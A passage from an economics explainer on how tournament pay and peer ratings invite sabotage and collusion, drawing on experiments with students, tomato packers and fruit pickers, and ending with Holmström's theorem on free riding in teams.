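In the three-person example, each of the weaker workers gains about seven percentage points from another unit of their own output, because it puts them closer to both rivals. Sabotaging one rival improves their position against only that rival, and it also helps the third worker, who does none of the work. According to Amegashie, Konrad called this the dispersion effect. It grows with the number of contestants. In Münster's simplest case, with n contestants, a unit of sabotage gains 1/(n − 1) as much as a unit of effort. With the costs in the worked example, each worker's sabotage would be half of their effort with two workers, a quarter with three and a twentieth with eleven.

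A firm can get a similar benefit by considering outside candidates for a promotion. Its employees can outperform an outsider by working harder, but they cannot spoil the outsider's work.

The dispersion effect depends on each act harming one person and having some downside for the saboteur. It may also fail if each attack helps the saboteur more than the last. This happens in a model from *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (2024), where a contestant's chance of winning is their share of everyone's combined strength. Suppose ten contestants each have a strength of 10, and one of them can halve any rival's strength. Attacking the first rival raises the saboteur's chance from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. After attacks on eight rivals, attacking the ninth raises it from about 16.7 percent to about 18.2 percent. If every attack has the same downside for the saboteur,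 the best plan is therefore to attack nobody or everybody.

Peer rating makes it especially easy to harm a rival, because a low score takes no more effort than a fair one. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests with Ability Heterogeneous Agents*, Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2019) examined more than 38 million ratings by about 75,000 people in 511 large contests. They estimate that strategic behavior may have influenced the outcome of up to 12 percent of the contests and 25 percent of the close ones. These figures include self-promotion as well as sabotage, so they are an upper limit on the effect of sabotage. Still, sabotage can evidently occur even when there are many contestants.

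### Feedback and handicaps

Employers often tell people where they stand in order to motivate them, but workers can use the same information to decide whom to sabotage and whether it is worthwhile. If two workers in the example learn that they are level with one stage to go, destroying one unit of the other's output raises a worker's chance of winning by about eight percentage points. If one of them is ten units ahead, it raises the chance by about one point. Chowdhury and Gürtler suggest that withholding such information is perhaps the most important defense against sabotage, since saboteurs who don't know who is leading cannot single out the leader. But it is hard to keep standings secret for long when people compete repeatedly and everyone sees who wins, so they suggest bringing in new contestants of unknown ability from time to time.

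Handicaps encourage sabotage by making contests closer. In the worked example, a head start that cancels a five-unit lead raises the returns to both effort and sabotage by about two-thirds. In some models, contestants even help a rival to make the contest less close, because both can then work less.

Amegashie reports that Brown and Chowdhury studied 9,646 British horse races from 2010 and counted interference as sabotage, such as one jockey forcing another off the racing line. There were 2,564 allegations and 847 guilty verdicts. Interference was substantially more likely in handicap races, where the better horses carry more weight. The horses were not randomly assigned to races, so some of the difference may have other causes.

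The benefit of a handicap is also less certain than the worked example suggests. In *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, Drugov and Ryvkin (2020) found no robust theoretical basis for the common belief that unequal ability reduces effort in single-stage contests. They too call this a discouragement effect, although it has nothing to do with sabotage. In one broad class of standard models, inequality can raise or lower total effort, and an employer who evens out such a contest may get more sabotage without more work.

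## Do people sabotage each other when paid by rank?

Saboteurs usually hide what they do, so company records contain little evidence of it. Economists have learned most about sabotage from experiments, where they can observe each harmful choice or compare what people report about a rival's work with an independent assessment.

### Counting a rival's envelopes

Carpenter and colleagues used an independent assessment. Their 160 students worked in groups of eight for half an hour, preparing real letters to candidates for a job in the economics department. For each one, a student completed a form letter, printed it, addressed an envelope by hand and put the letter inside, which took 60 to 90 seconds.

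When time was up, the students counted the envelopes in each other's boxes. They also opened one envelope from each box and rated the quality of the work from 0 to 1. A supervisor did the same. The students used numbers instead of names, and nobody learned how any particular rival had rated them.

Pay depended on the group:

- Under the piece rate, students earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by the quality rating. Fourteen envelopes with a rating of 0.8 brought in $11.20.
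- In the plain tournament, they earned the same, and the student with the highest total won a $25 bonus. Only the supervisor's assessment counted.
- In the tournament with peer ratings, both the piece rate and the bonus depended on the average assessment by the supervisor and the seven other students.

Some of the piece-rate groups also used peer ratings, though nobody in them could gain by marking others down. Their results were so similar to those of the other piece-rate groups that Carpenter and colleagues combined them all.

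A low rating could reflect poor work rather than sabotage. Carpenter and colleagues therefore hired a letter carrier from the US Postal Service, who had no stake in the outcome, to count every envelope and judge whether the post office could deliver it. They measured sabotage as the gap between the carrier's assessment and the students'. Some of that gap could reflect different standards, since the students also checked the letter itself for mistakes. But different standards would affect the piece-rate groups too, so those groups provide a baseline for how students rate one another when they have nothing to gain.

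| Average per student | Piece rate | Plain tournament | Tournament with peer ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes finished | 13.7 | 14.8 | 12.3 |
| Adjusted for quality, according to the carrier | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Adjusted for quality, according to the other students | 11.7 | 11.3 | 7.6 |

The bonus alone raised output by about 1.1 envelopes per student, an increase that just misses statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Once rivals' ratings counted, output fell by about 2.5 envelopes, to less than students produced with no bonus. The students also credited one another with two fewer envelopes than the carrier did, or about a fifth less, though they had been slightly generous under the piece rate.

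Students in the plain tournament marked rivals down by almost one envelope even though they had nothing to gain. Carpenter and colleagues therefore attribute about half of the two-envelope gap to an emotional reaction to competition and the other half to strategy. This assumes that the two effects add together, which the experiment could not test.

In the tournament with peer ratings, only nine of the roughly 280 counts that students reported of their rivals' output were zero, and almost half were exactly right. Purely selfish students would have reported zero for every rival, since they could do so anonymously and without penalty. The undercounting mainly affected students who had produced more than the person counting, which fits the prediction that saboteurs target the strongest rivals. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that a rival who was four envelopes ahead would appear to be only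 three ahead.

People showed less restraint when rating quality, as Carpenter and colleagues had expected. They marked down even a rival with the same output by almost 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Did fear of sabotage reduce effort?

After the ratings, Carpenter and colleagues asked the students whether they had expected the others to report their output correctly. Overall, 88 percent said yes, but only 60 percent did in the tournament with peer ratings, so nearly all the doubters were in those groups. When they accounted for this expectation, the effect of peer ratings on output disappeared. Students who trusted their rivals produced about as much as those on the piece rate, while doubters produced almost five fewer quality-adjusted envelopes.

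They conclude that output fell mostly because people who expect unfair ratings see less point in working. This is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that output fell. The students reported what ratings they expected only after they had rated one another, so those who had just rated a rival unfairly may have assumed that others had done the same. Careless workers may also have been more likely to expect bad ratings.

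The piece rate also depended on peer ratings, so the ratings reduced what students earned for each envelope. In the worked example, effort fell from 10 to 8 when sabotage spoiled a fifth of each worker's output. The students lost a similar share of the credit for their work and finished 17 percent fewer envelopes than in the plain tournament. They may have been responding to the lower pay per envelope as much as to a worse chance of winning the bonus.

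Even without sabotage, the bonus was expensive. It raised a group's quality-adjusted output by about 9.4 envelopes and its pay by about $34, so an employer would have to sell each envelope for at least $3.67 to recover the extra pay. These figures date from 2007, and the version Carpenter and colleagues published in 2010 reached the same conclusions about effort and sabotage.

### Wider spreads, more harm

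Carpenter and colleagues used only one prize, so they could not test the prediction that sabotage increases with the prize spread. *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2009) tested it with a more abstract game. The same four students played together for 30 rounds, one as an employer and three as employees. In each round, the employer chose the total pay and the gap between the winner's prize and the two losers' prizes. Each employee then chose a number for effort, which raised their own output, and a number for sabotage, which lowered the output of both rivals. Both cost the employee money, and the cost rose faster for sabotage. A random number represented luck.

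Sabotage averaged 5.7 units when everyone earned the same and 11 in tournaments. Effort rose too, from about 25 units to 38. As the pay spread widened, both kept increasing, but sabotage rose at about half the rate the theory predicts for people who care only about money, and effort at just over a third. As a result, moving from equal pay to the widest spread raised each employee's output by only about six units instead of the predicted 24.

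The employers chose the prizes themselves, so groups with wide spreads may have differed in other ways from groups with narrow ones. But the pattern is strong, and it agrees with the choices employers made when they could choose freely between contracts. They chose a tournament in 59 percent of rounds when sabotage was possible and in about 85 percent when it was not. Harbring and Irlenbusch describe a similar result from an experiment by Falk, Fehr and Huffman, in which employers chose smaller spreads when players could destroy all of a competitor's output.

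When the employer doubled the total wages, employees worked harder, as people in other experiments often do in return for a good wage, but they sabotaged each other just as much. Harbring and Irlenbusch suggest that this is because working harder both returns the employer's generosity and helps employees win, whereas giving up sabotage would return the generosity but lower their chance of winning.

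The number of contestants seems to matter less than the prize spread, at least in the laboratory. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2008), in *How many winners are good to have?*, found that the number of contestants had almost no effect on effort or sabotage. This is consistent with the dispersion effect, in which sabotage becomes less worthwhile as the number of rivals grows, because one act of sabotage in their game harmed every rival at once, so the saboteur did not share the benefit with bystanders. When they varied how many contestants won a prize, people worked harder if the numbers of winners and losers were balanced, although their model predicted no difference.

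### What restrains people

The 2009 game involved little money. The widest spread was worth about one euro, and a typical act of sabotage in a tournament cost about three cents. In the basic version, the instructions avoided words such as "sabotage", so students picked two numbers called A and B, with B standing for sabotage. Nobody risked losing a job or had to face a colleague afterward. Someone who chose a high B might never damage a colleague's work in an office.

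To test how much the neutral language mattered, Harbring and Irlenbusch ran another version in which they described the players as an employer and employees and called the harmful choice "sabotage". Average sabotage fell from 9.5 units to 7.1, and output rose by about a third. Sabotage fell most when pay was equal and players had nothing to gain from harming anyone. In tournaments, it fell only from 11 units to 9.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The label may therefore discourage pointless harm more than profitable harm. But they introduced the word and the workplace setting together, so it is impossible to separate their effects.

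Letting the employer and employees message each other had a much larger effect. Sabotage fell by more than half, to 4.4 units, and output more than doubled. Much of this happened because the groups agreed to avoid competition. Employers offered equal pay in 60 percent of rounds, compared with 29 percent without messages, and usually at the higher wage. Sabotage also fell in the tournaments that remained. These benefits were gone by the last round, when nobody had future cooperation to protect.

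Contestants in another experiment sabotaged less if their victims would learn who had done it (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues 2004, *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests*). Carpenter and colleagues' students were completely anonymous, so they may have rated their rivals more harshly than coworkers would in signed reviews.

The evidence is mixed on whether people sabotage each other less when they compete repeatedly. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) had participants compete at a real task, either against the same person every time or against a series of different people. Participants in fixed pairs chose sabotage less often, but did more damage when they chose it. They also used it far less effectively. They may have sabotaged less often because they feared retaliation, and done more damage because they were retaliating.

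Fixed pairs also performed worse at the task, mainly because the weaker participants did poorly. A person who keeps meeting a stronger rival may see little reason to try. Keeping the same people in competition can therefore lower performance even if it makes sabotage less common.

### Harm without a prize

Employees in Harbring and Irlenbusch's game paid to sabotage each other even when everyone earned the same wage. The sums involved were tiny, but they could not have done it for the money. They could see each other's output after every round, so some may have wanted to beat the others anyway. Others may have been spiteful, bored or curious.

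Dugar and Kamei cite a 2014 study by Charness and colleagues as evidence that a desire for status can be enough to cause sabotage. People in the study undermined their peers even though the rankings had no effect on pay. In the formula introduced earlier, the peer weight in their pay was zero, but they acted as if it were negative. An employer who replaces a tournament with a piece rate but continues to publish rankings may therefore still see some sabotage.

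Harming a colleague to gain status also complicates the standard definition of sabotage, which requires the saboteur to expect a material benefit. The harm is a means to an end, so it isn't spiteful in the usual sense. But because the gain is status rather than money, a researcher who looks only at pay would find no motive.

### Referees and rule changes

Sport provides better records than most workplaces, and a rule change can serve as a natural experiment, in which something other than the researcher alters people's incentives. Football leagues, for example, tried to encourage attacking play by awarding three points for a win instead of two. A draw still earned one point, so a win became worth three draws instead of two.

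*Sabotage in Tournaments*, by Garicano and Palacios-Huerta, compares each team's league matches with its matches in another competition, where the incentives had stayed the same, to separate the effect of the rule from other changes in the game. According to Harbring and Irlenbusch, the paper measures productive effort by the number of forwards and shots on goal, and sabotage by the number of defenders and yellow cards, which referees show for serious fouls. Both kinds of effort increased, and teams scored no more than before. They also played more conservatively once they were ahead.

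The comparison is careful, but its measures fit the word "sabotage" only loosely. Defenders are supposed to stop the other side from scoring, so adding a defender is legitimate play. Yellow cards are closer to the usual meaning, but they count only fouls that a referee saw and decided to punish. Harbring and Irlenbusch add that the contests were between teams, and that nobody can observe how demanding each kind of effort was for them.

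In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter (2012) used a 2009 rule change at the Judo World Championships to study sabotage, which they note is normally hard to measure because people hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler list the paper among several sports studies that confirm that competitors sabotage each other.

All these contests have referees, published rules and an audience. A judo fighter or footballer knows roughly what the penalty for a foul will be. An employee who deliberately withholds a message usually risks nothing, because nobody can prove that it was intentional. Evidence from sport may therefore understate how much sabotage occurs where nobody is watching. It could also overstate it, because professional athletes compete more directly than most colleagues do, and physical contact gives them more opportunities to do harm.

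### Inside companies

Drago and Garvey tried to measure something close to sabotage in ordinary firms. In a survey of Australian manufacturing published in 1998, they asked workers how willing others in their group were to help. Workers reported less helping where promotion incentives were strong. The theory predicts this, since a colleague's success makes one's own promotion less likely.

However, the workers had little reason to answer a sensitive question accurately, and the firms differed in more than their promotion systems. Harbring and Irlenbusch point out that company culture or sympathy between colleagues could have influenced the answers. The lack of help might also have led to the stronger incentives, because a firm where people dislike helping may need them to get anything done. Withholding help is also milder than sabotage, and workers who do it would not necessarily damage anyone's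 work.

Many large companies have nevertheless used some form of ranking. Harbring and Irlenbusch cite a 1999 estimate that a quarter of the Fortune 500 tied part of their employees' evaluations to comparisons with others. Some used forced ranking, in which managers must place a certain share of their staff in each grade, however good the whole group is. General Electric made the practice famous under Jack Welch, its chief executive from 1981 to 2001. Its managers had to identify the weakest tenth of their staff each year.

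The best-known complaints about sabotage concern the review system that Steve Ballmer introduced as chief executive of Microsoft. According to Chowdhury and Gürtler, top performers received bonuses and promotions, while those at the bottom often feared for their jobs. One engineer reported that "people responsible for features will openly sabotage other people's efforts". Microsoft dropped the system in 2013.

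Forced ranking creates a strong incentive of this kind, because a good engineer in an excellent team can end up near the bottom. The engineer's account is therefore plausible, but it is one person's description of what colleagues were doing and why, and it doesn't show how common the behavior was. Chowdhury and Gürtler also cite a 2013 article in which Oremus partly blames the review system for Microsoft's decline after 2000. Testimony about how employees treated one another cannot establish this much larger claim. A company can fall behind for many reasons, such as poor products or strong competitors, and nobody could observe how Microsoft would have done in the same years without the ranking.

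### Packers who rated each other

Dugar and Kamei recruited 630 vegetable packers in West Bengal, each with at least six months of experience, to pack tomatoes in a rented building. This gave the experiment some of the control of a laboratory while the packers did their usual job. They had three minutes to fill a basket, and were to pack as neatly as possible because careless packing bruises the fruit. Each packer's score was the number of tomatoes multiplied by a quality rating, and the highest scorer in each group of three won the larger prize.

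There were three prize schemes, each with a total of 1,400 rupees:

| Spread | Winner | Each of the two others |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 600 rupees | 400 rupees |
| Medium | 800 rupees | 300 rupees |
| Large | 1,000 rupees | 200 rupees |

These were large sums for the packers, who typically earned 400 to 600 rupees a day, although each was paid for only one of three rounds, chosen at random. In some sessions, an experienced packer from outside the groups counted and rated the baskets. In others, the members of each group assessed one another. The outside expert secretly assessed those baskets too, so Dugar and Kamei could check the members' assessments against an outsider's, as the letter carrier's assessments had made possible in the earlier study.

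The results for packers who worked under both the small and the large spread show the difference most clearly:

| Average score | Small spread | Large spread |
|---|---|---|
| Expert decides, expert's score | 73 | 87 |
| Peers decide, expert's score | 72 | 74 |
| Peers decide, peers' score | 66 | 51 |

When the expert decided who won, the large spread raised the average score by almost a fifth. When peers decided, real performance was hardly better under the large spread than under the small one, while the gap between the expert's scores and the peers' grew from 6 points to 23. As with the envelopes, most of the sabotage was done through low quality ratings. Under the large spread, packers took about four tomatoes off the average count but 20 percentage points off the quality rating. Across most of the sessions with peer ratings, the peers' assessments changed the ranking in 30 to 40 percent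 of groups, so the prize often went to the wrong person.

The packers still worked faster under the large spread when their peers were judging them. They packed 16 more tomatoes on average, but the expert's quality rating fell from 83 percent to 72 percent. In the sessions where the expert decided, speed rose by nearly as much and quality did not fall. One explanation is that packers took less care because they no longer expected anyone to give them credit for it.

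In the final round, packers could choose which of their two schemes to work under. When the expert decided who won, all 90 packers who had tried the small and large spreads chose the large one, even though the average prize was the same and the large spread was riskier and required more work. Dugar and Kamei suggest this is because people enjoy winning for its own sake. But when peers decided who won, 91 percent chose the small spread. Those whose quality ratings had fallen most under the large spread were the most likely to avoid it.

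Preferences were less one-sided when the spreads were closer together. With peers as judges, 77 percent preferred the medium spread to the large one, but only 43 percent preferred the small spread to the medium one. Many packers were evidently willing to accept some sabotage for a larger prize.

This is the best evidence so far that Lazear's argument for narrower pay gaps applies to real workers. However, Dugar and Kamei held the sessions with peer ratings in December 2023. In June and November 2024, they held the sessions in which the expert decided, with packers from different villages. Some of the difference between the two sets of sessions could reflect the season or the people. The comparison between small and large spreads does not have this problem, because the same packers worked under both. Each contest also lasted only minutes, between people who would not compete with each other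 again. Regular coworkers might be kinder to one another, or might act on old grudges.

Dugar and Kamei also tested whether packers would give up money to avoid sabotage. They cut each small-spread prize by a quarter and raised each large-spread prize by a quarter. This made the average prize about 583 rupees under the large spread and 350 under the small one, a difference of roughly half a day's wage. With peers as judges, the packers still avoided the large spread.

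## When do competitors agree to slack off?

Most of the tomato packers who faced unfair ratings individually chose a milder contest. Competitors can also make a contest milder together, by agreeing not to try very hard. Lazear and Rosen exclude such agreements from their model by assuming that contestants "do not communicate or collude".

A fixed prize pool makes this kind of pact attractive. If everyone cuts their effort by the same amount, luck decides the ranking just as it did before, and the employer still owes both prizes. Two workers who each went from ten units to none would lose $100 each under a piece rate of $10 per unit, but nothing in the tournament. The fixed pool protects workers from an employer who underreports output, but it also guarantees their pay if they produce nothing.

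### The temptation to break the pact

In the worked example, with prizes of about $163 and $37, workers who compete each net $50 on average after the cost of effort. If neither makes any effort, each still has an even chance of winning and nets $100 on average, while the employer pays $200 and gets nothing in return.

In a single round, though, either worker would do better to break the pact. If one secretly puts in effort e while the other idles, the first worker's expected payoff is

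37 + 125 × (chance of winning with a lead of e) − e²/2.

A worker who betrays an agreement to slack off does best with an effort of about 5.5, which gives an 86 percent chance of winning. Expected pay is about $145.50 and the effort costs $15, leaving about $130.50. The betrayed worker still expects about $54, slightly more than from honest competition.

Workers who compete repeatedly have more to lose. Suppose they can see each other's effort and will idle until one of them breaks the pact, after which they compete in every round. Let δ be the value now of a dollar in the next round, which is lower if they are impatient or might not meet again. Keeping the pact is worth 100 + 100δ + 100δ² and so on, or 100/(1 − δ). Breaking it brings $130.50 once and $50 a round afterward. The pact can therefore hold if

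100/(1 − δ) ≥ 130.5 + 50δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 100 ≥ 130.5 − 80.5δ, so δ must be at least 30.5/80.5, or about 38 percent. Coworkers who expect to compete again next month would easily meet this condition. A pact could therefore last, but workers may not form one, because competing hard in every round is also an equilibrium.

In this example, a wider prize spread makes a pact to slack off easier to sustain. With a spread of $42 instead of $125, the pact holds only if workers value the next round at least 47 percent as much as the present one, which is a higher threshold than at $125. A wider spread makes breaking the pact more tempting, but it also makes the competition that follows more exhausting, and the second effect is stronger here. The possibility of sabotage also makes the pact easier to sustain. It lowers the threshold at the $42 spread to 45 percent, because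 workers face sabotage as well as hard work once the pact breaks down.

### Fruit pickers who held back

The best-known evidence that workers hold back under relative pay comes from a British fruit farm. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) uses the farm's personnel records to compare pickers' productivity under two pay schemes. Under the first, each picker's pay depended on their output divided by the average output on the field that day. Total pay was fixed, as in a tournament, but each picker's share depended on how far they were above or below the average as well as on their rank.

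Suppose 40 pickers each pick 50 kilos and earn $50. If they all pick 25 kilos instead, they still earn $50. If one picks 51 kilos while the others pick 50, that person gains about 97 cents and each of the other 39 loses about 2.5 cents because the average rises, so the peer weight is negative but tiny.

During the season, the farm switched to a piece rate, so a fast picker no longer reduced anyone else's pay. Bandiera and colleagues found that the average worker was at least 50 percent more productive under the piece rate. A selfish picker would have had little reason to speed up, because in the example, at $1 a kilo, the gain from picking an extra kilo would rise only from 97 cents to a dollar. The researchers conclude that under relative pay, pickers had given some weight to the harm that fast work did to the others.

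This comparison follows one farm over time, so changes in the fruit or the pickers' experience could explain part of the rise. Those changes less easily explain the evidence about friendship. People held back more under relative pay when they worked alongside friends, but relationships among workers didn't affect productivity under the piece rate.

Pickers might hold back among friends out of altruism, because they care what their friends earn, or out of collusion, because they expect their friends to do the same and would resent it if they didn't. The farm grew one crop on low plants, where pickers could see each other, and another on tall, dense shrubs, where they could not. Purely altruistic pickers would hold back on both crops. Bandiera and colleagues found that workers held back only on the low plants, so they ruled out pure altruism.

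That conclusion seems sound, but it doesn't prove that the pickers had an agreement. They may have wanted to look considerate, or feared being disliked, without expecting anything in return. The two crops also differed in ways other than visibility. For example, tall shrubs need a different picking technique, which could change how people respond to pay.

Friends can also influence each other's pace without any agreement. Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2010) studied workers whose effort had no effect on anyone else's pay, and found that people worked faster alongside friends more able than themselves. Some of the pickers in the 2005 study may have been matching a friend's speed, but that alone would not explain why the presence of friends lowered productivity only under relative pay. Tacit collusion, in which people hold back as long as they can see others doing so, remains the most natural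 explanation of the 2005 results.

### What holds a pact together

The fruit farm suggests that people need to see each other's effort to keep a pact to slack off. In the worked example, a worker who sees only output would struggle to tell a breach from good luck. A breach adds about 5.5 units to a rival's output, while luck varies that output with a standard deviation of about 3.5. If the worker assumed a breach whenever output was above the midpoint between its expected levels with and without one, they would miss about 22 percent of real breaches. They would also end the pact by mistake about 22 percent of the time when the rival had kept to it.

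Large groups find it harder to collude. *Collusion in Large Contests* (Brookins and Jindapon, 2024) analyzes a contest in which each player's chance of winning equals their share of the total investment. If n players agree to invest nothing, each wins 1/n of the time, but anyone who breaks the agreement can win the whole prize with a trivial investment. For the agreement to last, δ must be at least n/(n + 1), which is 67 percent for two players, 80 percent for four and 91 percent for ten. The figure for two is higher than the 38 percent in the worked example because players who keep the agreement can't win by luck once someone breaks it. Impatient players can still sustain an agreement to invest less than usual, rather than nothing.

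Brookins and Jindapon also ran an experiment in which groups of four competed for a prize of 120 tokens. They set δ at 0.8 in some sessions, just enough to sustain an agreement to invest nothing, and at 0.5 in others. People invested about 11 tokens less when δ was 0.8 and future rounds mattered more. However, they did not collude on average, since the estimated averages under both conditions stayed above the 22.5 tokens that selfish players should invest in a one-off contest.

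Several of these conditions also affect sabotage, and not always in the same direction:

- A small group can collude more easily, but each member also gains more from sabotage. Two rivals for a promotion may therefore settle into a comfortable truce or fight very hard.
- Repetition allows people to punish both hard work and sabotage, but the punishment may itself be sabotage.
- Visible effort helps colluders notice a breach and helps saboteurs choose a target.

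Side payments are the most powerful support for a pact. If the winner in the worked example agrees to give the loser half of the prize spread, about $63, both end up with $100 whoever wins. This turns the tournament into a flat wage, so neither worker can gain by working or by spoiling the other's output. The pact can hold even if they compete only once, as long as they are sure the winner will pay.

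No court would enforce an agreement among competitors to slack off. Zhijun Chen (2005), in *Divide and Conquer*, imagines that it is enforced by the head of a rival office, who will win a promotion if the competitors' office does badly. Informal agreements need no enforcer. IZA World of Labor's *Internal hiring or external recruitment?* describes a small department whose members have worked together for years and understand, perhaps without saying so, that whoever wins the promotion will be generous to the rest. Each of them then gains less by winning, and they may all become complacent.

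An agreement among competitors can help the employer if workers agree only to stop sabotaging each other. In the earlier example with sabotage and a $42 spread, this would double the value of each worker's remaining output from $16.67 to $33.33. Harbring and Irlenbusch's game showed a similar improvement when players could exchange messages, but the employer took part in those conversations, unlike in a secret pact among workers.

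Ishihara and Muramoto (2019), in *Cooperation or Collusion?*, similarly find that agents who can monitor each other can use sanctions either to encourage hard work or to prevent it. Paying them more than they need to stay strengthens these sanctions, since each agent has more to lose if the relationship breaks down.

### Remedies and what they cost

An employer could refuse to pay the prizes if total output falls below a target. This would stop a pact to do nothing, but workers could lose their prizes through bad luck that affects them all, and an employer who alone sees the output figures could invent a shortfall. Zhijun Chen rules out such a target by assuming that nobody can verify output well enough to write it into a contract. He also thinks that planting a spy would usually fail to prove collusion.

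Economists have therefore looked for ways to divide the workers. Ishiguro's *Collusion and discrimination in organizations* (2004) shows that the best contract for preventing collusion gives identical workers different pay schemes. According to Zhijun Chen, however, this method can get effort only from the favored worker. The employer removes the other worker's incentive, so that worker has no reason to join a pact or to work.

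Zhijun Chen looked for a way to get both workers to exert effort. In his model, each produces either a good or a bad result, and the better result wins the prize. He first considers an employer who openly favors one worker when both results are good. This approach fails if side payments are free and enforceable, because the workers can adjust the payments until each expects as much prize money as before.

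The method works better if the employer picks the favored worker at random and tells only one of the two workers who it is. An informed worker who is the favorite will demand better terms for joining the pact, and one who isn't can pretend to be and demand the same. The workers can discourage this lie by making more money depend on who wins, but they can't stake more than the whole prize. If the prize is large enough, no agreement to always idle can satisfy both workers. Under the best pact they can still make, both work when the informed worker is the favorite and both idle otherwise.

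This scheme is expensive. Suppose working costs a worker $10 and raises the chance of a good result from 40 to 80 percent. Without collusion, a prize of $50 is enough to make both workers try. If the favorite wins 90 percent of the ties between good results, and each worker is equally likely to be the favorite, the prize has to be about $117, and both still idle half the time. The employer can make the informed worker the favorite more often, but the necessary prize grows without limit as the chance of that approaches 100 percent. The scheme also depends on a secret that the informed worker cannot prove to anyone.

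Unequal treatment may even encourage collusion. In *Managerial Collusive Behavior under Asymmetric Incentive Schemes*, Guigou and de Lamirande (2015) found that managers paid for relative performance were more likely to collude when their incentives differed. They note that this contradicts the usual view, so the case for using unequal treatment to prevent collusion depends heavily on the model.

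Recruiting from outside is a simpler remedy, because outsiders are not part of the pact. Kong-Pin Chen (2005) argues in *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device* that it can prevent collusion as well as reduce sabotage. Bertomeu (2007), in *Can labor markets help resolve collusion?*, reaches a similar conclusion about tacit collusion when an employer always keeps jobs open to outsiders. In the worked example, an outsider with an effort of 10 wins the winner's prize against two idle insiders more than 95 percent of the time, so each insider can expect only about $40 instead of $100.

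Outside competition also hurts insiders who do work hard. Adding one equally capable outsider cuts each insider's chance of winning from a half to a third, which lowers their expected pay after the cost of effort from $50 to about $29. The employer may have to raise pay to keep them. *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion* (Chan, 1996) adds that outside competition weakens insiders' incentive to work. In the worked example, an extra unit of output still raises an insider's chance of winning by about eight percentage points when there is one outsider, but by only about four when there are eight.

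Chan suggests giving insiders a head start to restore their incentives, and firms seem to do something like this. IZA World of Labor cites a study of 1,035 changes of chief executive at large American firms, in which only 18 percent of the new executives came from outside, which is consistent with a bias toward insiders. But a large head start also protects an agreement among insiders to slack off. With a ten-unit head start, the two idle insiders in the example would be level with the outsider, and one of them would win the promotion two times in three.

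## What does team pay cost in effort?

In a tournament, hard work hurts rivals, so workers who agree to hold back spare each other that harm. Under team pay, hard work helps colleagues, but each worker receives only part of what their own effort adds.

### One share among many

Suppose that n workers in the worked example divide the value of their joint output equally. Another unit is still worth $10, but the worker who produces it receives only 10/n dollars. Effort costs e²/2 as before, so each worker stops at

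e = 10/n.

Output is then worth 100/n dollars per worker and effort costs 50/n² dollars, which leaves a surplus per worker of

100/n − 50/n².

| Team size | Effort per worker | Surplus per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | $50 |
| 2 | 5 | $37.50 |
| 3 | 3.3 | $27.78 |
| 6 | 1.7 | $15.28 |
| 11 | 0.9 | $8.68 |
| 12 | 0.8 | $7.99 |

The team's total output doesn't grow with its size. A team of twelve produces ten units, the same as a team of two, so adding workers only spreads the work among more people.

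Workers free ride even if they expect their colleagues to work hard, because another unit of effort brings a worker 10/n dollars whatever the others do. The best choice of effort is therefore always 10/n. In a team of two, each nets $50 if both work at the efficient level of 10. If one cuts back to 5 while the other carries on, the first nets $62.50 and the other $25. If both cut back, each nets $37.50, less than if both had worked at 10, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

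Even so, $37.50 is far more than the $8.33 per worker that the best two-person tournament yields when workers can sabotage each other. Team pay keeps this advantage until the team has twelve members. This compares one team of twelve with the same twelve people competing in six pairs. One tournament among all twelve might do better than six pairs, because sabotage is less worthwhile when there are more rivals. An employer could also form six teams of two, if the work allows it.

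### Holmström's theorem

A team could divide its output unequally or pay some members bonuses at certain levels of output. But Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that no sharing rule makes efficient effort an equilibrium when the members must divide all of the output among themselves, however large or small it is. The theorem applies to teams of two or more people who care only about their pay and their own effort, and who can see the team's total output but not who contributed what.

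*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004), a set of lecture notes, begins by arguing that effort is efficient only if each member keeps working until another dollar of output takes a dollar's worth of effort. Members will do this voluntarily only if each receives all of that last dollar, which is impossible because their shares of it add up to one dollar.

Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules under which pay changes smoothly with output. A team could instead cut everyone's pay sharply if output fell just short of the efficient level. The full proof rules out that scheme too, because nobody knows who shirked.

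Suppose two workers each produce ten units and output depends only on effort. If one produces nine, that worker saves $9.50 in effort and output falls by $10. To deter this, the pay rule must cut that worker's pay by at least $9.50. But either worker could have caused the shortfall, so the rule must cut each worker's pay by at least $9.50, or $19 in total. Their total pay can fall by only $10, because they always share out exactly what they produce. In a team of n people, the necessary cuts come to roughly n times the lost output.

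Team pay can reduce effort because a person's effort adds more for the group than it brings that person. Malenfant varied this gap when testing language models.

The theorem does not apply if someone can measure each person's contribution, since a piece rate then works. It can also fail if members dislike risk (Rasmusen 1987). After a shortfall, such a team can fine every member except one, chosen at random, and give that person the proceeds. Total pay still equals output, but the risk of a large loss deters members more than its average size would suggest. The scheme requires members to have enough money to pay the fines.

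### Letting an outsider keep the money

Holmström's solution drops the requirement that members receive everything they produce. In Border's version, each member gets a fixed bonus if the team reaches the efficient output and nothing if it falls short. In the example without luck, the bonus could be $60 each for a joint output of twenty units. Each worker would spend $50 of effort to earn it, and would lose all of it by cutting back. If they produced only nineteen units, an outsider would keep the whole $190. Holmström concluded that firms with an owner who is partly separate from the workers have an advantage over partnerships that distribute all their output.

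The method can also work when output depends on luck. Suppose the owner pays each worker about $163 if joint output reaches twenty units and about $37 if it doesn't. With the luck in the worked example, another unit from either worker raises the chance of reaching the target by about eight percentage points, which is worth $10 to that worker. Both therefore choose the efficient effort of 10. The two payments are the same as the tournament prizes, but here both workers always receive the same payment, so each gains as much from a colleague's extra unit as from their own.

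However, both workers idling is also an equilibrium. If one makes no effort, the other has almost no chance of reaching twenty units alone and may as well idle too.

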